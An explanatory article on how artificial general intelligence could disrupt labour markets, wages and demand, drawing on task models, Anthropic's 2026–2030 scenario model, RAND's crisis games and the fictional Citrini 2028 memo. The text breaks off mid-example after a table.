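# Economic disruption from artificial general intelligence and human dependence on machines

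## Why general AI could differ from earlier machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can perform every task humans can. It interests economists because most people live by selling their work, and AGI could compete with all of them at once. This could eliminate jobs, lower wages for some, cause fast growth, and shift income from workers to the owners of machines. A longer-run concern is that people might come to depend, on terms they do not set, on machines they cannot replace or give up without severe loss.

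Economists have worried for two centuries that machines could harm workers. In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles of Political Economy*, in which he withdrew his earlier opinion that machines benefit every class and argued that they could injure labourers. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes called this worry technological unemployment, meaning that people might find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected the problem to be temporary, and wages did rise. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek (2024) estimates that average returns to labour have grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who thinks that AGI would be different therefore has to explain why wages rose before and why that explanation would not apply to AGI.

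### All tasks, or all cognitive tasks

Companies that build AI define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists three of their definitions. Microsoft describes a machine that matches people at "all tasks", OpenAI one that outperforms them at "most economically valuable work", and Google one that equals them at "most cognitive tasks". Definitions can also vary within a single paper. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) defines AGI in terms of all tasks in its abstract and all cognitive tasks in its introduction.

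The narrower meaning is right for some purposes. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and touch because its subject is the mind, and it does not claim to predict automation. For wages, though, the choice of definition matters a lot. A machine that could do all cognitive work would still leave roofing and much of nursing to people. Displaced office workers could move into such jobs and push down pay there, while the shortage of workers for physical tasks would limit how fast the whole economy could grow. Korinek separately assumes that robots guided by AGI will do any physical work soon after AGI arrives, though he concedes in a footnote that such robots will probably take more than five years. His economic conclusions therefore depend on a forecast about robotics as well as one about software. Below, AGI without qualification means AI that can do all tasks, including physical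 ones.

Some definitions of AGI are based on the labour market rather than on specific abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a family of them, in which AGI is whatever can do most or nearly all valuable work as well as people and more cheaply. One version sets the threshold at 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025, and counts a role once a machine could fill it, even if no employer has installed one. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) separates the share of tasks that AGI could do from the share that firms hand over to it. The second share also depends on cost, profit and the difficulty of reorganising, so a machine may be able to do a task for years before any firm finds it worth buying.

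### A job as a bundle of tasks

Most of the economics in this field uses a task model, which describes production as many tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the example of making a shirt, which requires design, fibre production, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, transport and sales.

A job consists of many smaller tasks. O\*NET, the American database of occupations, lists teaching as one of an economist's main tasks. Korinek and Suh divide teaching further: planning the course, recalling theories, preparing slides, speaking, understanding a student's question, setting and grading problems, and judging from students' faces whether they have followed. A machine may do some of these well and others badly, and as long as that is the case, the job survives in altered form.

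Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, and augmentation means that AI helps a person do it. The same software can do both. Gans' *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and has more time to understand the client and test a strategy. AI has automated the reading and augmented the lawyer. Gans also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 per cent. That is comforting if clients want much more legal work once it is cheap and if people keep the remaining 10 per cent, but AGI would do that part too.

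How much a cheap machine helps the people who work with it depends on how easily one task or input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. They call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 for labour and capital within American industries, where capital means produced assets such as machines and software. At 0.8, if wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 8 per cent less labour per unit of capital, so they spend slightly more on labour relative to capital than before.

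When one complement becomes very cheap, spending shifts towards those that are still scarce. Computers do an immense number of tasks, yet households spend only a tiny part of their income on computers and software, and many times more on housing or health care, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out. A bottleneck is a task or input that limits total output because nothing else can replace it, and those who supply it earn well. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls bottlenecks "weak links" and gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix very quickly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert.

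The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest is the capital share. It can fall while total pay rises, because

total pay = value added × labour share,

where value added is the value of output less the materials and services that went into it. Take an industry with value added of 100 and a labour share of 60 per cent, so that workers receive 60. Suppose that a new machine raises value added to 120 and cuts the labour share to 55 per cent. Workers now receive 66. If the machine had raised value added only to 105, with the same fall in the share, they would receive a little under 58. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that workers have less to fear from brilliant machines than from "so-so" ones, which are barely better than the people they replace. Automated customer service is their example.

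Competition between employers pulls pay towards what one more worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Suppose one more baker would add £150 a day to a bakery's takings after the cost of ingredients. The owner gains by hiring at any wage below £150 and loses above it, and if other bakeries are also short of bakers, their offers push the wage up towards £150. An employer with few rivals can pay less. Now suppose a machine adds the same £150 and costs £20 a day to run. No owner then has a reason to pay a baker much more than £20. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives the general version of this result for an economy with AGI, in which wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

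### Why earlier machines raised wages

Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others, and the output of cheap machines made the remaining human tasks more valuable. New tasks also appeared that people did better than machines. In American agriculture, the labour share fell from 33 to 17 per cent between 1850 and 1870 as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread. Workers and spending moved to industry, which used far more labour. The labour share in industry rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890 as factories created jobs for machinists, line workers and clerks. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who describe this history, call the loss of tasks to machines "displacement" and the arrival of new human tasks "reinstatement".

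They also estimate both effects for the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent, so they nearly cancelled out, and total pay per head grew by 2.5 per cent a year. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.7 per cent a year, reinstatement fell to 0.35 per cent, and growth in pay per head dropped to 1.33 per cent. Slower productivity growth accounts for more of the drop in pay growth than the change in tasks does. The estimates are also indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat any fall in an industry's labour share that wages and capital costs cannot explain as displacement, so a fall with another cause, such as firms gaining the power to raise prices, would also count as automation. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that new tasks arrive automatically and on time.

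If machines can do the new tasks too, the old reason for rising wages no longer holds. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their model that people have the advantage in new tasks. That was a reasonable assumption for reapers and spreadsheets, but it is false by definition for AGI. Korinek and Suh argue that innovation mostly recombines small mental operations that people have always performed. Prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions for an AI system, looks like a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a draft, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before. On this view, a machine that had mastered all such operations could do a new job as soon as the job existed.

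Korinek models the change by altering one formula. In the industrial age, output is Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Firms can build more capital but not more workers, so workers are the bottleneck and their pay rises with output. With AGI, the formula becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is computing power and robots. Adding M to L makes machines and people interchangeable, and firms can keep adding machines.

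The plus sign is also the easiest part to dispute. Korinek lists work that might stay human even when machines can do it, including therapy and childcare, where clients want a real person, sport and ballet, religious offices, and posts such as judge and legislator, which the law reserves for people. He expects many of these niches to shrink as trust in machines grows, but that is a judgement about future tastes and laws, not a result of his model. Whether some work stays human matters a great deal, because Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that the labour share goes to zero if machines take every task, while the capital share goes to zero if some tasks stay with people for good. Two centuries of experience with machines don't settle the question, because none of those machines met the definition of AGI.

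### Three things that work does

People would lose more than wages. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his own research, Korinek writes that work in a modern economy is the bottleneck of production, the main source of income for most people, and how people of working age spend most of their time.

These functions could fail separately, and the remedies differ. A government could replace lost wages with payments from public funds. Korinek is fairly unconcerned about how people would spend their time, since those who value work for its own sake could go on working for low pay or none. He sees a case for public action only if work also has benefits that individuals overlook, such as creating social ties or keeping politics stable. The bottleneck function is harder to replace, because a monthly payment to someone whose work no firm needs restores the income without making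 any firm need the work.

### Forecasts, and a statement by economists

Korinek wrote in late 2024 that AI systems were approaching or exceeding human performance in many domains. In a June 2026 talk to the Bank of England, published as *Transformative AI*, he said that AI "could soon" outperform people at all cognitive tasks, with self-replicating robots to follow. He reported that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and that better methods were making each unit of it about two and a half times as effective each year. Together, these increase effective computing power about tenfold a year, but the amount of paid work AI can do reliably cannot be calculated from that figure.

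Forecasts of AGI range from a few years to most of a century. Korinek reports that in surveys from the 2010s, the median AI researcher expected it in the second half of this century. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, estimated 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Early in 2024 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said about five years. Heads of AI companies know their own systems best, but they also profit when investors believe them. Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* treats the pace of AI progress and the importance of barriers to adoption as the two core disputes behind the disagreement about jobs. AGI and its economic effects would not arrive at the same time. Jones and Tonetti find that explosive growth takes decades to arrive even if machines eventually do everything, because the tasks that limit output are automated slowly.

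On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Tom Cunningham and Korinek, who was then on leave at Anthropic, organised it. *We Must Act Now* warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society".

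More than 200 people signed the statement at first, including 16 Nobel laureates and, according to Fortune (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, nearly 2,000 had signed, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) named signatories from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Axios attributed the broad agreement to short and vague wording, which seems correct, since the statement uses "may" and "could" and names no policy. The statement is good evidence that leading economists no longer regard the possibility as fanciful, but it does little to establish how likely it is.

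John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had directed the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, answered that the AI industry already has a direction, because pursuing AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports a separate statement by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also signed, that societies should choose democratically rather than trust the outcome to market forces, which might leave most citizens behind.

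Bengio worries about how gains and power are divided between workers and owners, rich and poor countries, and citizens and those who govern them. A separate question is whether people as a whole keep the gains and the power or lose some of either to AI systems. Samuel Butler was already asking this about machines in 1863. A country could solve one problem without solving the other. It might share the income from its machines equally among all its citizens but leave every important decision about production to the machines. Another might keep its machines under firm human command, with ten people giving the commands and everybody else owning nothing.

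## How an early economic shock would unfold

An economic shock is a change that comes faster than workers, firms and public institutions can adjust to it. A change can be large without being a shock. The American labour share fell by a little more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI causes nearly the same fall in four years. People would then have a tenth of the time to change occupation, as would governments to change taxes and benefits.

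A firm can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 0.63 per cent of office and professional workers normally leave that work each month. Departures can therefore cover the loss if AI removes 0.3 per cent of these jobs a month, but firms have to lay people off if it removes 2 per cent. According to an essay from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the best one can hope for is a "Goldilocks" rollout, slow enough for workers to learn to use AI in their jobs.

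The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model in September 2026. It covers the United States from 2026 to 2030 and divides workers into two groups. AI affects only the group in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which makes up 62.4 per cent of workers. The other group includes everyone else, from electricians to cooks. None of the scenarios includes AGI, because machines in them cannot do the second group's work, such as wiring a house.

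### From tasks to output

The model starts with the share of human tasks that AI could affect, weighting each task by the pay it earns. Korinek and colleagues estimate this share at 14 per cent for mid-2026, based on the work for which people already use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They then estimate how often people use AI on those tasks, which they call diffusion. For example, a law firm that uses AI to review one contract in ten has a diffusion of 10 per cent for that task. They estimate that diffusion across the whole economy is also 10 per cent in mid-2026. Multiplying 0.14 by 0.10 gives 1.4 per cent, the share of human tasks that people or firms now do with AI.

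The next ingredient is the gain on each piece of work. In the middle scenario, "substantial change", AI affects 30 per cent of tasks by 2030, diffusion reaches 40 per cent, and AI raises productivity by 57 per cent wherever people use it (0.45 in logarithms). The rise in overall productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital, is then roughly

labour share × tasks affected × diffusion × gain = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

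or about 3 per cent. The labour share enters because human tasks account for only 60 per cent of the cost of production. GDP rises by much more, 8.3 per cent, mainly because firms build machines to do the automated work, which makes the capital stock 13.8 per cent larger than it would have been.

AI raises productivity by roughly the same amount whether it replaces people or helps them, but the income is distributed differently. A lawyer who reviews a contract with AI's help still collects the fee. If AI reviews the contract alone, the whole payment goes to the machine's owner, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. The model therefore also needs to include the number of new human tasks that appear for each task lost, and the share of AI use that replaces people. Claude usage gives a rough estimate of that share. Users hand over a whole task in about half of their chats, and businesses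 that connect Claude to their own software do so about three quarters of the time.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human tasks that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
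| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Workers also do better if firms can build machines quickly. Owners of chips and data centres can charge high rents and keep most of the gain while these are scarce, but as supply grows, rents fall and more of the gain goes into wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in what capital earns. In the extreme scenario, the average wage then ends up 9.7 per cent above the path it would have followed without AI. If the capital stock grew by only 1 per cent instead, the average wage would end up 9.2 per cent below that path. They argue for the higher figure because computing equipment attracts finance from all over the world and takes only a year or two to build. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not supply that much capital, so anyone who doubts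 that the construction boom can continue should expect lower wages than they project.

### From displacement to unemployment

In the model, displacement causes unemployment mainly because searching for new work takes time and wages adjust slowly. If people could change occupation overnight and accepted whatever wage employers offered, displacement would cause no unemployment.

An unemployed accountant can look for work as an electrician, but will take longer to find it than an unemployed electrician would. Korinek and colleagues measure this disadvantage with American survey data from 2010 to 2019. Of the cognitive workers who found a job after a spell of unemployment, 19 per cent found it outside cognitive work, while 11 per cent of other workers who found a job moved into cognitive work. After allowing for the number of jobs in each group, they calculate that searching in the other group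 is about 17 per cent as effective as searching in one's own. Among cognitive workers, managers and professionals switched less often (10 per cent) than sales and office workers (28 per cent).

The figure stays at 17 per cent in the modest scenario but falls to 8 in the substantial scenario and 4 in the extreme one. The argument is that crossing into other work gets harder when many people try at once and employers have not yet created the jobs. That is reasonable, but the exact numbers are guesses, because AI has not displaced enough people for anyone to measure this. Growing occupations also need time to recruit. Each month they advertise a tenth of the jobs they need to fill in the modest scenario, and half in the extreme scenario.

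The other friction is that wages adjust slowly. If wages for cognitive work fell at once to the level at which firms wanted to keep everybody, few people would lose their jobs. But employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so they cut staff instead. In the model, wages close half of the remaining gap to that level each year. In the extreme scenario, the speed of adjustment largely determines whether cognitive workers suffer lower wages or unemployment. With instant adjustment, their wages fall 42.2 per cent below the no-AI path and only 2.6 per cent of them are unemployed. With very slow adjustment, their wages are 2.8 per cent above the path and 24 per cent are unemployed. Korinek and colleagues say that economists have no agreed value for this speed and that the evidence is mixed. People who keep their jobs seldom take pay cuts, whereas displaced workers who find new jobs typically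 earn 10 to 20 per cent less.

### Three scenarios for 2030

With these frictions, the three sets of assumptions lead to very different economies at the start of 2030.

| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
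| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The wage figures compare wages in 2030 with what they would have been without AI, not with wages today. Without AI, wages in the model grow by 1.67 per cent a year. In the substantial scenario, cognitive workers' wages in 2030 are 0.3 per cent below that path, but still over 5 per cent higher than in mid-2026. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that presents the model to the public, describes these wages as "essentially flat", which is true only of the comparison with no AI. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn roughly 6 per cent less in 2030 than in mid-2026.

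The labour share also needs to be read with caution. The model starts from 60 per cent, the conventional American figure, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that workers' share hit a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The size of the fall is more informative here than the starting level.

### The extreme case, and why electricians gain

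In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all human tasks, and people use it 60 per cent of the time when they could, so it is used for 30 per cent of human tasks. AI does nine tenths of these alone, or 27 per cent of all human tasks, and helps a person with the other 3 per cent. No new human tasks appear. Since the affected tasks are all in cognitive occupations, AI does or helps with nearly half of the work there.

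Of every 1,000 people in the American labour force, about 600 normally have cognitive jobs, 362 have other jobs and 38 are unemployed. In the extreme scenario, by 2030 about 471 have cognitive jobs, 410 have other jobs and 119 are unemployed. Cognitive occupations have lost 129 jobs, while the others have gained only 48. Under the model's formula, about 500 people would be in the other occupations if workers could switch freely, so only about a third of the necessary shift into those occupations has happened by then.

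The headline of NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning* put the loss at one in five jobs. As the article explains, that figure covers only cognitive employment, which falls by 21.5 per cent. Across all occupations, the number of people in work falls from 962 to 881, or about one job in twelve.

Electricians gain because workers at a bottleneck usually earn well. A new building needs plans, permits and wiring. If AI makes the plans and permits cheap and quick, developers start more buildings, as Anthropic suggests in a similar example, all of which need wiring. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so extra plans are a poor replacement for missing electricians. Firms bid against one another for the available electricians, and displaced managers cannot retrain fast enough to compete with them. Managers are instead among many people looking for the cognitive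 work that remains.

The electricians' advantage should not last. Once people have had time to move, everyone in the model earns the same wage, which is typically higher than it would have been without AI. But during the transition, workers as a whole gain almost nothing from the boom. GDP is 1.32 times as large and the labour share is 45 per cent, so labour income is about 60 per cent of the earlier GDP (1.32 × 0.45), the same as before. The extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 per cent higher. A transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP could restore cognitive workers' income, though Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for one on that scale.

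A smaller boom could be worse for workers. In one variant, Korinek and colleagues combine the capabilities, diffusion and productivity gain of the substantial scenario with the automation and slow re-employment of the extreme one, and assume that capital is hard to expand. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of GDP. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation and fear it more than brilliant machines.

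### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to find out which scenario the public considers likely. The company asked when AI would do each of eight tasks, from routine business emails to a Nobel-worthy discovery, as well as a skilled professional. It also asked how widely people would use AI at work, how much time AI would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

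The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which puts capabilities between the substantial and extreme scenarios. The median for diffusion is 40 per cent, the same as in the substantial scenario. Respondents expect 47 per cent of AI use to replace people, which is less than the substantial scenario assumes and close to the modest figure. But they expect a slower return to work than in the substantial scenario, with about eight months of searching compared with three in normal times. Opinion varies widely, with 39 per cent expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40 per cent saying that it never will.

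Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions for 2030. At the median, GDP is 8.6 per cent above the no-AI path and unemployment is 4.6 per cent, almost exactly as in the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranges from 3 to 19 per cent. Anthropic reports that about one respondent in ten has views matching the extreme scenario.

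The model derived these GDP figures from the survey answers; the survey did not ask people to forecast GDP. For everything the questionnaire left out, such as the creation of new tasks and the supply of capital, the model used the substantial scenario's values, so some of the agreement with that scenario comes from these shared values. People also seem to judge AI differently when the work is their own. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 per cent of knowledge work by 2030, but they put the figure at 27 per cent for their own working hours.

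### What the model leaves out

The model has no robots that can do physical work, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. Better robots would remove the electricians' advantage and leave displaced office workers with fewer jobs to move into. The model also leaves out financial crises, political resistance to data centres and catastrophes caused by AI, and it cannot show how job losses reduce spending and so cause more job losses. It assumes that a manager who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full pay from the first day, whereas in the past people who changed occupation after losing a job have often taken a large pay cut. Displaced workers would therefore probably lose more than they do in the model.

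Growth could also be faster than in the model. The share of GDP that goes to research rises from 3.5 per cent in 2024 to 4.1 per cent in 2030 with or without AI, so AI speeds up discovery only by making the economy larger. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent bigger than it would be without AI. More than one economist who reviewed the paper thought that this underestimates how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Self-improving AI enters the model only through the assumed productivity gains.

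Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* recalls a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent. Only the extreme scenario, at 11.9 per cent, falls within that range. The paper shows what would have to happen for unemployment to rise that far, including that AI creates no new cognitive tasks for people, but a reader could easily mistake this for support for Amodei's warning.

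Anthropic also sells AI, so it benefits if customers and investors believe that AI will transform the economy, and some of the starting values come from the use of its product. Eighteen economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, reviewed a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. According to Anthropic, some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show. The best protection against bias is that the equations and assumptions are public, and readers can replace any number they distrust in an online version of the model.

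### Why the effect could be small

The modest scenario's GDP gain of 1.6 per cent is only slightly above an estimate that Acemoglu published in 2025. Acemoglu's method and the productivity formula above both add up the cost savings from AI on each task, weighted by how much the economy spends on that task. People who expect very little from AI and people who expect a transformation can therefore use the same formula and disagree only about its inputs.

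By that formula, the extreme scenario raises productivity about twenty times as much as the modest one. It assumes that AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, that the gain on each is about 2.7 times as large, and that diffusion is three times as high, and the formula multiplies these together. Diffusion differs most between the scenarios, so how fast firms adopt AI matters at least as much as what it can do.

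The evidence on how quickly AI will spread is mixed. In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, and these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Most of them used it for few tasks and only some of the time, so Korinek and colleagues start from 10 per cent. In the extreme scenario, that figure reaches 60 per cent in three and a half years, which would be slower than the recent spread of chatbots but much faster than that of most earlier technologies. Firms can take a long time to reorganise work around a tool they are already able to use. AEI, an American think tank, quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who argued that even if AI progress had stopped with the models of 2025, there would still have been a decade of major changes as people worked out how to use them.

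*From AI boom to economic bust*, an article by an Oxford academic in The Korea Times, argues that the boom would be weak because much of a rich economy consists of care, construction, hospitality and personal services, where AI does little for productivity. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20 per cent. That is still more than twice the gain in the substantial scenario. The calculation also goes by industry, whereas Korinek and colleagues go by occupation, so it leaves out the managers, accountants and clerks who work for hospitals and building companies.

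The essay is more persuasive about obstacles. The faster AI advances, the faster countries have to modernise power grids, business practices and education, yet investment in Britain and the United States is stagnant or falling. Delays in modernising would make a shock less likely by slowing AI down. Low mobility, however, would make any given amount of displacement harder to absorb, because the new jobs will mostly be far from the old ones. Americans, Britons and northern Europeans move home half as often as they did fifty years ago, largely because housing and childcare are expensive and public transport is unreliable. The model has no geography, so it leaves this problem out.

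As some of the reviewers suggested, cognitive occupations might not shrink. If legal advice became much cheaper, clients might buy so much more of it that firms hired additional lawyers. The model's demand elasticity of 0.5 makes this less likely, because demand grows by less than the cost falls, and even AI that assists lawyers leaves them with some time that no client will pay for. Published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one. If it is above one, employment would grow in work where AI assists people, although automation would still displace workers. This may be the model's most important unsettled parameter, and all three scenarios use the same value for it.

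Even so, the substantial scenario is not far-fetched, and it does not depend on AGI. It roughly matches forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023, and AEI notes that most such forecasts treat AI as a general-purpose technology like earlier ones.

### RAND's crisis games

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) uses tabletop games to explore how officials would respond to an economic shock, which a model of job losses can't show. The American research institute ran 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026, most with ten to 16 players and each about two hours long. The players came from America, Europe and Asia, and included people who had worked in government, leaders of companies and civil-society groups, AI policy researchers and think-tank staff. RAND presented them with a crisis that AGI had already caused and asked them to work out what it meant and how to respond. Note-takers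 recorded the discussions on a standard form, an internal AI tool combined the notes, and RAND's staff checked the result.

Players in nearly every game expected the safety net to fail, because AGI could displace whole categories of workers far faster than unemployment systems, retraining or job programmes could respond. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, those systems would face more than three times the normal number of unemployed people. Chicago Booth warns that overly generous benefits push up the wages employers have to offer and so reduce job creation, and it sees no easy response to unemployment that is large but not universal.

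The players also worried that income-tax revenue would shrink just as the need for public spending surged. The model supports a milder version of this worry. In the extreme scenario, total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so revenue from taxes on pay need not collapse. But pay would be a much smaller share of GDP, so a government that wanted its revenue to keep up with the economy would have to tax capital more. If capital were scarce and the average wage fell, the players' worry would be more justified.

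Players also worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist governments. They found no good answer to competition with China, since faster adoption of AI could worsen unrest at home, while slower adoption could weaken the United States' economic and geopolitical position.

The games cannot show how likely these failures are. Girven, one of the RAND researchers, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Every game began with the crisis already under way, so the players never had to judge whether it would happen. The players were also a selected group, and their agreement shows what experienced people worry about, which may differ from what would fail.

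RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, so that it starts when displacement passes a set threshold. The timing of the scenarios is a good reason to do this, because they stay close together until the end of 2027 and separate quickly afterwards. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing, but an unrelated economic shock could hide the early signs. A government that waited for clear evidence could have about two years left before 2030.

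## Whether a productivity boom could cause a slump

People who lose their pay buy less, so the firms that sell to them need fewer workers. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out this effect. If the effect were strong enough, AI could raise what the economy can produce while lowering what it actually produces. A slower danger is that young people who earn less also save less, so over several generations a country might end up with fewer of the buildings and machines that make its workers productive. The two arguments need separate treatment because they make opposite assumptions about what owners do with their income.

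### A memo from an imaginary 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini (2026) published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional market report dated June 2028. It was written by James Van Geelen, Citrini's founder, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur (Brady 2026). The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* notes that they were careful to call it a scenario rather than a forecast.

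In the story, companies begin laying off office workers in early 2026 because AI can do their work. Profits rise, share prices climb, and the companies spend the savings on more AI. The displaced workers take worse jobs, which pushes down pay in those jobs too. One former product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 driving for Uber. These people spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy still more AI to protect their profits, which Citrini calls a "feedback loop with no natural brake".

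The imaginary economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies start defaulting on their loans in the next quarter, and trouble then spreads to mortgages. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, by June 2028 in this scenario, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent from its high and unemployment is 10.2 per cent. That unemployment rate is slightly below the 11.9 per cent in the extreme scenario for 2030, but it comes about a year and a half sooner.

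Share prices fell on the Monday after publication. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, lists drops of 821 points in the Dow Jones index, nearly 13 per cent in IBM, 9 per cent in the investment firm KKR and 6.6 per cent in the delivery company DoorDash. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Investors had also been selling software shares for some time, and new American tariffs took effect that week. The fall shows that investors were nervous about AI, but it is weak evidence that they found the whole story likely.

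Finviz quotes the strategist Joachim Klement, who replied that people who sell gloomy newsletters earn more than people who sell useful information. That may explain why such stories are common, but it doesn't show where this one is wrong.

### Where the money goes

Every sale is income for someone. The national accounts therefore add up the economy's output by who buys it:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports.

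Citrini gives an example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, which is why weak sales do not stop it from buying AI. Of the $30 million that employees lost, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, which pass it on to chip makers, builders, power companies and their own shareholders. The other $15 million stays with the company as profit or goes to customers as lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who receive this money spend less of it than the employees did.

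The memo's best-known phrase is "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (Hybrid Horizons, 2026) explains it as GDP and profits rising while households, cut off from the income, stop spending. *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities, objects that measured output cannot rise while total demand collapses. If GDP is higher, consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports must be higher too.

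Flight is right about the accounting, which is a valid objection to the phrase "Ghost GDP" but does not rule out a slump. GDP can rise while most households see little benefit, provided that investment absorbs the extra output. The early part of the memo fits that description, because companies put their profits back into computing power. In that case, "Ghost GDP" is a dramatic name for a data-centre boom whose proceeds go to few people. By mid-2027, real GDP in the memo's story is falling, which breaks no accounting rule.

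A small example shows how such a slump could happen. Suppose an economy produces output worth 1,000. Workers receive 600 and spend 90 per cent of it, and owners receive 400 and spend 40 per cent. Households therefore spend 540 + 160 = 700, and investment and government purchases account for the other 300. AI then shifts 60 in income from workers to owners.

| | Before | Income shifts | Firms cut production |
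|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 |
| Workers' income | 600 | 540 | 491 |
| Owners' income | 400 | 460 | 418 |
| Household spending | 700 | 670 | 609 |
| Investment and government purchases | 300 | 300 | 300 |
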